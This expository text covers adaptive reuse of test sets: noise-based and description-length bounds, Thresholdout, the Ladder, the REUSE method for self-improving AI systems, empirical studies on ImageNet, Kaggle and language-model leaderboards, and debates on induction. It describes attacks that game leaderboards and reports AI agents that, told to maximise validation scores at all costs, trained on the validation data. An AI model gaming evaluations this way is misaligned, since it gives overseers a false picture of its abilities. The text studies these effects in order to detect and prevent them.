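In the theory of adaptive data analysis, an analyst asks $k$ questions, each about the probability that some statement is true of a fresh draw from the distribution. A model's error rate is one such probability. Someone who holds $n$ independent draws from the distribution must answer each question to within $\tau$, and the analyst may use all earlier answers to choose the next question.

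If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, $n$ has to grow only like $\log k/\tau^2$ to keep the observed averages within $\tau$ of their true values. With adaptive questions, the observed averages can be much less accurate. For the majority-vote attack, keeping the bias $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$ below $\tau$ takes more than $k/(\pi^2\tau^2)$ points, so the test set must grow in proportion to the number of questions.

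Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that adding random noise to every answer reduces the requirement to about $\sqrt k$, apart from logarithmic factors and a somewhat worse dependence on $\tau$. It may seem odd that less precise answers give more accurate results. The majority-vote attack shows how this can happen. If each reported score contains noise with standard deviation $\tau$, much larger than the sampling error $1/(2\sqrt n)$, the competitor often reverses the wrong sheets, and the bias falls to about

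$$\frac{\sqrt k}{2\pi n\tau}.$$

Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives $n=\sqrt k/(2\pi\tau^2)$. Holding the bias to 2 percentage points against 10,000 random sheets would take about 2.5 million test points with exact scores, but about 40,000 with 2 percentage points of noise in the scores. This calculation covers only one attack, whereas the theorem covers every way of choosing questions.

Lower bounds show that any efficient method needs a test set of order at least $\sqrt k$ to answer $k$ adaptive questions accurately. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer much more than $n^3$ such questions from $n$ draws. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to order $n^2$, which matches the noisy method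 apart from logarithmic factors.

In both proofs, the analyst knows the distribution but not which points were drawn. The analyst works out from the answers which points are in the sample, then asks a question on which those points are unrepresentative. The analyst identifies the points with a technique for tracing pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, so that a blend of several copies can be traced to at least one of the customers who made it. Here each data point corresponds to a customer, and the list of answers to the blended copy. Encryption prevents the person answering from learning anything useful about points outside the sample.

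These limits assume that secure encryption is possible and that the number of possible data points grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. If each point has around $n^2$ yes-or-no features, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even with unlimited computing time. For data with fewer features, Dwork and colleagues' method can answer nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

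A cruder solution is to split the test set and use a new part after each round of adaptation. If 10,000 points are split into ten equal parts and each part is used to test one model, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all ten estimates fall within it. This works well for a few rounds but not for hundreds.

### Counting the possible messages

An error bound can survive adaptation if little information about the test set reaches the developers. Suppose this information always takes the form of one of $M$ possible messages, such as a list of yes-or-no replies. Fix the training data, the developers' habits and any random numbers they use. Each message then leads to one particular model, so at most $M$ models could ever come out of the process. That list exists before anyone draws the test points, even though nobody has written it down. Hoeffding's inequality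 applies to each model on it, and a union bound over the whole list gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\hat R(f)-R(f)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for whichever model $f$ the developers end up with. Dwork and colleagues call this the description-length approach, because a message with $M$ possible values takes $\log_2 M$ bits to write down.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 submissions to a test set of 10,000 points and gets a yes-or-no reply to each. If every pattern of replies is possible, $M=2^{1000}$ and the margin at 95% confidence is about 19 percentage points. Now suppose each reply says whether the model improved on the best so far, and exactly five do. Five improvements can fall among 1,000 submissions in $\binom{1000}{5}$, or about 8 trillion, ways, and the margin is about 4 points. That margin holds only if the team fixed the number five beforehand.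 If the team instead divides the failure probability equally among all possible numbers of improvements, the margin for five is about 4.5 points.

The majority-vote attack shows that the first of these figures has the right order of magnitude. The attack uses only one bit per sheet, whether the sheet scored above or below half. With 400 sheets, the bound permits an error of 12 points, and the attack produces more than half of that.

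*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the bound to AI agents that develop models and learn only whether each model beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. The margin is narrower for early improvements because fewer sequences of feedback could have led to them.

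The counting argument itself works without i.i.d. test points. If a bound for dependent data fails with probability at most $\beta$ for each model chosen in advance, it fails with probability at most $M\beta$ for the model chosen after the messages.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test set, or holdout. The analyst has full access to the training data. For each model, the algorithm does the following:

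1. It computes the model's average loss on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it reports the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a condition that researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one data point changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Bayes' rule connects this to the error bound. Write $S$ for the test set and $Y$ for everything the analyst has been told. Then

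$$\frac{\Pr(S=s\mid Y=y)}{\Pr(S=s)}=\frac{\Pr(Y=y\mid S=s)}{\Pr(Y=y)}.$$

If most other test sets would have produced the same replies with nearly the same probability, the right-hand side is close to 1. The replies then barely change how likely each test set is, so the analyst can treat the holdout almost as a fresh sample. This holds whatever the analyst does with the replies, because they are the analyst's only information about the holdout.

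The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of models that overfit the training data stays somewhat below $n^2$. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, it reported an accuracy within a few points of the truth instead of the false 63%. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

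The theorem's constants are very large. It requires about 54 million holdout examples to answer 1,000 questions with a budget of five and an error of at most 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their simulations than the proof requires, and wrote that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, limits the number of possible reply patterns instead of adding noise. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, even one that doesn't concern an average, such as whether fitting the same model to the holdout gives very different parameters. A "yes" signals a problem, and the algorithm stops after $B$ of them, so $m$ questions can produce at most about $m^B$ patterns of replies. SparseValidate detects overfitting but doesn't report a corrected score.

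### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a competition needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. It compares each submission's error on the test set with the lowest error published so far. If the new error is lower by more than a step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. The lower bounds for adaptive questions don't apply, because most submissions never get their own score.

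Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the published figure can fall at most about $1/\eta+1$ times. The whole history of replies follows from the rounds in which it fell and the new values. For $k$ submissions, Blum and Hardt show that there are at most

$$M=\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}$$

possible histories. The description-length bound then limits the sampling error, and the step adds at most $\eta$ more. A small step makes the published figure more precise but allows more histories. The best compromise gives an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

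With 10,000 test examples and a step of 5 percentage points, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 for a million. This guarantee is weak, but a thousand times as many submissions add only three points. The margin is much wider than the 4 points for five improvements because the Ladder's bound has to cover about 21 improvements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of one point would take about a million test examples. It also describes how a competitor can get around the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, and so get a score each time.

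The original majority-vote attack does little against the Ladder. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so $k$ random sheets set only about $\log k$ records, and the competitor soon stops learning. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a modified attack that works against the Ladder. In simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$, or 3 percentage points for 10,000 labels, mostly neutralised the modified attack.

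Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new score when a model improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They describe this test as heuristic because its usual justification assumes that the models are independent of the test set. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the method produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores. Allouah and Duchi prove that publishing only new records can lose most of its protection when a leaderboard ranks models by many criteria.

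### REUSE: telling a self-improving system only what was adopted

AI systems can now propose changes to their own prompts, code or training, test them on a benchmark and keep those that seem to help. Over hundreds of rounds, such a system may adapt to the benchmark. Sun and colleagues proposed REUSE, a method that aims to ensure, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, that every change adopted over the entire run is a real improvement.

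In each round, the system proposes $K$ candidates. REUSE compares each one with the current version on the same $n$ test tasks, using only the tasks that one of them passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most one half. REUSE therefore computes the probability of getting at least as many wins from a fair coin, and the candidate qualifies if this probability is small enough. If several qualify, REUSE promotes the one with the largest observed gain. It reports to the system which candidate was promoted, if any, but no scores.

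The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the test tasks are i.i.d. draws, independent of the initial system, its development data and its random numbers. This would fail if the language model proposing the changes had been trained on the test tasks. The second is that the test tasks influence later candidates only through the promotion decisions. This would fail if the system could read its scores in a log file.

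Under these assumptions, each possible history of decisions determines the next candidates without any further reference to the test set, so REUSE can apply a union bound over histories. Suppose $p$ promotions have occurred before round $t$. They could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time, which makes $H_{t,p}=\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories. REUSE allows each comparison a failure probability of

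$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\cdot\frac{w_t}{K}\cdot\frac{v_p}{H_{t,p}},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\qquad v_p=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The weights $w_t$ spread the error budget over the rounds and so deal with repeated testing. One factor of $K$ covers selection among the candidates in the current round. The number of histories covers adaptation, with the weights $v_p$ dividing the budget among the possible numbers of promotions. Adding up all the comparisons that could ever arise gives

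$$\sum_{t,p}H_{t,p}\,K\,\delta_{t,p}=\sum_{t,p}\alpha\,w_t v_p\le\alpha\Big(\sum_{t\ge1}w_t\Big)\Big(\sum_{p\ge0}v_p\Big)=\alpha,$$

because each set of weights sums to 1. REUSE spends part of each $\delta_{t,p}$ on the test and the rest on a lower limit for the size of the improvement. These lower limits add up to a guaranteed minimum for the total progress.

Later changes need much stronger evidence. Suppose $\alpha=0.05$, each round has eight candidates, and the test uses half of each $\delta_{t,p}$. A candidate that differs from the current version on 100 tasks must then win 67 of them in the first round, but 91 in round 200 after three promotions. Sun and colleagues prove that some such increase is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules, because otherwise a system that receives only the decisions could eventually force a false promotion.

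### The trial of REUSE

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task from Covertype, a public dataset about forest cover. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a classifier for 200 rounds. There were 30 runs with each method at each of two test-set sizes. A promotion counted as false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The results with 2,000 test points include these:

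| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | Share false | True improvement, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate with any gain | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Search that keeps a pool of top versions ("Elite") | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

The share of false promotions therefore fell from up to 20.7% to 0%, with almost no loss of true performance. But the Bonferroni rule, which doesn't account for adaptation, also produced no false promotions at either test-set size, so the trial doesn't show that accounting for adaptation was necessary with this language model. REUSE's guarantee would matter more for a system that exploited the feedback more effectively.

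REUSE did much better than the Bonferroni rule with 2,000 points, but the gap was smaller with 10,000 (7.19 against 6.90). One possible reason for the gap is that the two rules ended up testing different candidates, since each promotion changes what the language model proposes next. A more lenient test doesn't readily explain it, because with the settings in the example above, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the Bonferroni rule from the seventh round on and after any promotion.

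The false promotions also did little harm in this trial. Promoting the best candidate whenever it showed any gain led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, but the final classifiers were as good as those from REUSE. Their scores on the reused test set overstated the improvement by only about 0.4 points. Many of the false promotions may have been changes with almost no effect, and even the check on 50,000 examples is uncertain for those. If two versions disagree on 2% of the examples, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 0.06 points.

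## Why have much-used benchmarks misled less than the theory allows?

Much-used benchmarks have probably misled less than the theory allows because ordinary developers learn little about a test set from its scores. In the worst case, someone combines many weak clues from the scores about individual test points, whereas most developers try familiar methods and keep what clearly works. Several similar explanations fit the evidence, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks with a single score, so it may not apply to leaderboards that rank language models by many criteria.

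### Rebuilding two famous test sets

If years of reuse have inflated the scores on a test set, those scores should fall on a new test set built the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost ten years of heavy use, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

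With $\hat R$ and $R$ as before, and subscripts for the old and new test sets and the distributions behind them, the rise in a model's error has three parts:

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptation}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

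Sampling error is only about one point for test sets of this size. For a single model, we can't separate the other two parts, but a comparison of many models gives a clue. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their new accuracies lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7,\qquad\text{ImageNet: new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2.$$

Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, but the best models lost less accuracy on new images than weaker ones did. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% on the old set to 95.5% on the new one, and the weakest in a published selection fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If a third of every point gained on the old set had come from adaptation, and the new images were no harder, each of those points would have brought only two thirds of a point on the new set, and the best models would have lost the most.

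A slightly harder test set would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(\text{skill}-\text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed and all rise by the same amount, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every classifier. On this scale, one percentage point of accuracy is a much larger step near 98% than near 75%. If we estimate the fall from one network, ResNet-110, which went from 93.5% to 85.2%, the model predicts 95.3% for the best classifier and 72.4% for the weakest, both within a percentage point of their actual scores.

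The argument doesn't rule out all adaptation. Recht and colleagues point out that adaptation could have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Some adaptation could also have lowered the slope unnoticed. If harder images alone would have given ImageNet a slope of 1.3, adaptation could account for 15% of every point gained and still leave a slope of 1.11.

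It is also unclear what made the new images harder. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, using different rules for how many paid workers had to recognise the category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set under one rule and 2.1 points higher under another, so small choices in assembling a test set can change accuracy substantially. But the 11.8-point drop occurred on the set they had matched to the original. Workers selected its pictures 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the original, so how often workers selected the pictures can't explain the drop.

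### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle competitions usually avoid the problem of harder images by splitting the hidden test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part decides the winner. When the split is random, systematically higher accuracy on the public part suggests adaptation. Blum and Hardt noted in 2015 that competitors often complained on Kaggle's forums about such inflated scores.

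In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The busiest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. With that many submissions, one attacker using the majority-vote attack on unpredictable yes-or-no labels could have raised the public score by about 12 points. The real submissions had nearly equal public and private scores, even among the top tenth. In another large contest, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point higher than their private scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

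A more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce in several contests, especially among the top submissions. The test assumes that submissions are independent, which they weren't, but some mild overfitting probably occurred.

Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had much larger average gaps than the others. One wasn't split randomly, another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and the other three each had a public or private part with 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but by the earlier reasoning about units of independence, 10,000 recordings of seven people wouldn't be enough.

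### Similar models, many classes and clear improvements

One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If model A's score is close to its true accuracy and model B has the same true accuracy, B's score can be far off only through luck on the 15% of images where one is right and the other wrong. The ordinary union bound doesn't account for this overlap, so it counts B as an entirely new chance of error.

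Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, all fixed in advance, one could test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images while keeping every model's score within one percentage point of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence. The union bound gives about 257,000, and a bound that uses the similarity between models gives about four times as many. Because the margin of error grows so slowly with the number of models, the same improvement would narrow the margin by only about 4% for a fixed number of models.

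Similarity between models could help much more against adaptive reuse, but only if it extended to all the models that developers might have built after seeing different scores. Mania and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they could measure similarity only among models that developers had built. Similarity also helps explain why rankings hold up, because it reduces the chance error in the difference between two models' scores. For two models with 75.6% accuracy, this error has a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points if they agree 85% of the time and 0.27 points if their mistakes are independent.

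The number of classes may also matter. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities if there are 1,000. In the bound that Feldman and colleagues proved in 2019, going from two classes to 1,000 shrinks the square-root term by a factor of about 22. This may have protected ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the Kaggle contests scored by AUC, a measure for two-class problems, also showed little overfitting.

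Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the best earlier result act as if the Ladder were reporting their test scores. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their own results to favour this explanation over another, that researchers build only a limited range of models.

In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring possible overfitting by the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild the model. The expert knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If a short description is enough, the description-length bound applies.

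### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

An AI agent, unlike a human researcher, can start with no memory of earlier runs. Bertran and colleagues used this to test Arora and Zhang's idea on eight datasets, with tasks that included predicting income from census records, recognising images and modelling language.

An agent called the explorer tried up to several hundred versions of a model and saw each one's validation score. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received this summary and the training data, but not the explorer's code, its notes or the validation data. All the agents were instances of Claude Opus.

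The reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three exceptions were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test on six of the datasets, reproducers given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. One language-modelling strategy departed from the default settings in about 30 ways, yet a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance, though performance dropped sharply with eight tokens.

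The 5% criterion is generous. If the explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer can be more than four points worse and still pass. On the sentiment task, even a blank summary led to 91.1% accuracy on holdout data, close enough to pass against a 94% model. The criterion could miss a small amount of overfitting. The explorers' holdout results are better evidence against overfitting, since they stayed close to the validation results on all eight tasks.

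The formal guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for an arbitrary 32-token summary allows an error of 19 points. The actual summaries were mostly shorthand for standard networks and settings, a far smaller set than all 32-token strings. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to use this to tighten the bound.

On all eight datasets, explorers that were told only whether a model beat the best so far did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, because they evidently didn't need the detailed scores that an attack would exploit. On the five classification tasks, a refined version of the counting bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

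### The runs that overfitted on purpose

If a gain comes from peculiarities of the validation set, a short summary shouldn't be enough to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this by telling explorers to maximize validation performance at all costs and letting them read the validation examples. On some tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or by adding wrong labels.

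In 38 of 102 cases, the explorer's validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result. In each of these 38 cases, reproducers given summaries of up to 128 tokens, four times the earlier limit, failed to match the explorer. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, a false-alarm rate of 9%.

However, these explorers overfitted by training directly on the validation examples, not by learning from scores. The experiment therefore shows that the check detects this blatant form of misuse. It is unknown whether the check would detect a gain of one or two points from ordinary adaptive reuse, because the explorers that saw only scores showed no overfitting.

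### Tuning 36,000 models

Under the textbook rule, researchers must not choose a model's settings, such as its learning rate, by test score. Many do it anyway, partly because the official test labels for some benchmarks are secret, so researchers tune models and report results on the same labelled set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five datasets.

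They did 30 runs for each of eight network designs per dataset. In each run, they made a new random split of the data, trained the network with 30 randomly drawn combinations of settings, and picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. The inflation is the second winner's test accuracy minus the first's. The table gives the range of inflation over the eight designs, in percentage points, next to the standard deviation across runs of a design's test accuracy when the winner is picked by validation accuracy.

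| Dataset | Inflation | Run-to-run variation | Designs that overtake another if only they are test-tuned | Designs that overtake another if all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
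| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run variation. When all designs were tuned on the test set, the ranking changed in only two places, where adjacent designs with almost equal accuracy swapped. The best design on each dataset stayed the same.

Rankings stay the same because each design's reported score is its highest of 30 on the same test set, which inflates all the scores by a similar amount. This doesn't apply when a test-tuned model is compared with a validation-tuned one, because only the test-tuned score is inflated. On RTE, the language model BERT ranked fifth with 67.9% when all designs were tuned on validation data. Its test-tuned score of 69.6% would have put it third, ahead of two designs whose validation-tuned scores were about 68.5%. The inflation would presumably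 also differ if one team tried 1,000 combinations and another tried 30.

The rankings in the table use averages over 30 runs. Within a single run, which is closer to a real leaderboard, tuning on the test set instead of the validation set reordered an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of designs.

Fregonara and colleagues drew all the settings at random, without using earlier scores to choose later ones. Their experiment therefore measures selection from a fixed list, not adaptive reuse, and the ordinary union bound covers such selection. They acknowledge that inflation could be greater with search methods that learn from earlier results.

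### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder protects against overfitting to a benchmark because a single score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria and users can weight them as they like.

Suppose three models are evaluated one after another, with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average loss of 0.4 against 0.5. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both, with a loss of 0.1. Each model therefore sets a record under some weighting, although the third has the same average loss as the first. The number of models that can successively set records by a fixed margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and developers get more feedback about the test set from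 every record.

Allouah and Duchi ask how large a test set must be to estimate the best score so far, under every weighting that users request, for $k$ adaptive submissions. At a fixed accuracy and confidence, the answer is

$$n=\begin{cases}\text{order }\log k,&\text{for any fixed number of criteria},\\ \text{order }\sqrt k,&\text{once the number of criteria reaches a constant times }\log k.\end{cases}$$

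Answering $k$ arbitrary adaptive questions takes a test set of order $\sqrt k$, so the Ladder loses its advantage when there are enough criteria. When $k$ is a million, its natural logarithm is only about 14, although the unspecified constant could make the required number of criteria several times larger. Announcing only which model is best, without any scores, doesn't avoid the problem. Restricting users to one criterion at a time helps, because the number of criteria must then be of order $k$ before the test set has to be of order $\sqrt k$.

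They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using published records of models' results on each question. The attacker picks two existing models with complementary strengths and submits thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every question to one of the two. The final router sends each question to the model chosen by most of the routers that received favourable feedback.

With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new record for the average. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions.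 The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap across trials.

| Benchmark | Score gap, single score | Score gap, many criteria | False winners, single score | False winners, many criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

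No final router ever came first on the held-out questions. Even with a single score, the attack often succeeded when the rule released every new record, however small the improvement. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with many criteria.

These attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi don't claim that ordinary developers behave like this, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal work. To find out, researchers would have to identify which comparisons developers used to guide later models, then test the resulting gains on fresh data.

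### Test items in the training data

A benchmark can also mislead through contamination, when its test items have entered the training data. Adaptive reuse passes information to developers gradually through scores, whereas contamination gives the model the questions themselves, often with the answers, so even the first evaluation can be badly wrong. When Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on test data, every network reached at least 98.9% accuracy on those data. AI agents will contaminate their own training if their instructions push them to, as did the explorers that Bertran and colleagues let read the validation examples.

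The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle has little bearing on contamination in language models. Most of the ImageNet models learned from a fixed training set, but developers train language models on huge collections of text that may include published benchmarks. Comparing public and private scores can't reveal contamination if both halves of the test set have leaked, because both scores rise together.

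This also limits the main experiment of Bertran and colleagues. For most tasks, they split one public evaluation set into validation and holdout sets. If Claude had memorised useful facts about the whole set, the validation and holdout results could still agree. For ImageNet, they banned pretrained networks to remove one source of such knowledge. They also note that the explorers improved gradually, which suggests that they weren't recalling answers. They recommend repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training ended. LiveBench tries to limit contamination by regularly replacing its questions.

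### Reporting only the best score

Selective reporting can mislead even if the test set is new and no item has leaked, because the best of several scores is partly luck. A developer might privately test 30 variants of a model on 10,000 questions and publish only the highest score. If each variant has a true accuracy of 50% and errors are independent, the published score will be about one percentage point too high on average.

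Fregonara and colleagues give examples from practice. For the smaller language tasks, the developers of BERT trained the model from several random starting points and kept the version that scored best on the labelled set they used for evaluation. A test of up to 10,000 random starting points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet found that unusually good scores were easy to obtain, even though scores varied little on average. In 2026, Koleiev and colleagues showed that a model deliberately tuned to the test could reach the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how the body handles drugs. Allouah and Duchi add that the commercial value of a high rank now gives language-model developers a reason to game evaluations.

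The union bound can correct for selective reporting if readers know how many variants the developer tested, but a leaderboard that shows only the published score leaves out that number.

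## Can these assumptions be tested, or must they be taken on trust?

Data can refute some of these assumptions but can't prove any of them. For example, a test can detect that the order of a dataset matters, which is evidence against i.i.d. sampling. If the test detects nothing, the data may still violate the assumption in some other way, or future data may violate it.

A dataset doesn't identify the distribution that produced it. Suppose a record lists 1,000 mangoes as good or bad, in an order that looks random. Independent flips of a coin could have produced this record, but so could a process that could produce only this list. The second process isn't i.i.d., because each position has its own fixed outcome. It also fits the record better than any coin, since the record has probability 1 under it. If we still prefer the coin, it's because of what we already believe about mangoes.

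David Hume posed the general problem in the eighteenth century. We expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones because they have done so before, but this reasoning assumes that the future will resemble the past. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, takes up a weaker version of the problem by asking whether we can tell reliable inductive methods from unreliable ones.

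### The dispute over "Reliable Reasoning"

In their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni offered statistical learning theory as a partial answer. Their *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009) argues that justifying an inductive method requires a way to assess how likely its conclusions are to be correct. Uniform convergence provides one for any class of rules with finite VC dimension, as long as the data and the new cases are independent draws from one distribution.

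The statistician Glenn Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, calls this starting point "a very special assumption" and doubts that many applications justify even exchangeability. Leibniz raised a similar doubt in his correspondence with Jacob Bernoulli. In 1703 Bernoulli wrote to him that if the younger person had outlived the older in 1,000 of 1,500 pairs, we could conclude that this outcome is twice as probable as the reverse. Leibniz answered that "new diseases attack mankind", so past deaths set no limit on what may happen later.

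Shafer also explains how methods designed for i.i.d. data can work on data that are not i.i.d. They rely more on a stable relation between inputs and labels than on a stable distribution of inputs. The mangoes can come from a different orchard every week, as long as the chance that a mango of a given colour and softness is good stays the same from week to week.

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, reply that the assumption is a good place to start. They think it is reasonable for some useful tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the theory still works well enough if conditions change slowly. Researchers have also extended much of the theory to processes that mix. This is a fair defence of the theory, but we would still have to assume that future change will be slow enough or that the process will go on mixing.

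In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2009) worries that preferring methods that succeed under every possible distribution, even if they learn slowly, reflects "extreme empirical caution". Harman and Kulkarni answer that proving worst-case theorems doesn't commit anyone to preferring such methods. The caution is also uneven, because the theorems cover every distribution, however strange, but assume that a single one generates the data. As Strevens notes, assuming a fixed regularity of this kind means assuming that nature is uniform in a certain way.

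Zhao finds that no algorithm can decide, for every class of rules definable in arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite. This further limit on what we can test remains even if the data are i.i.d. It is less troubling in practice, because we can choose a class whose VC dimension we know, whereas we usually can't choose the process that generates the data.

### Betting against exchangeability

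The most general tests of exchangeability work like a gambling game. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes a player who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability. If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair and the player is unlikely to get rich, so a large capital is evidence against exchangeability. The player's capital is called a conformal test martingale.

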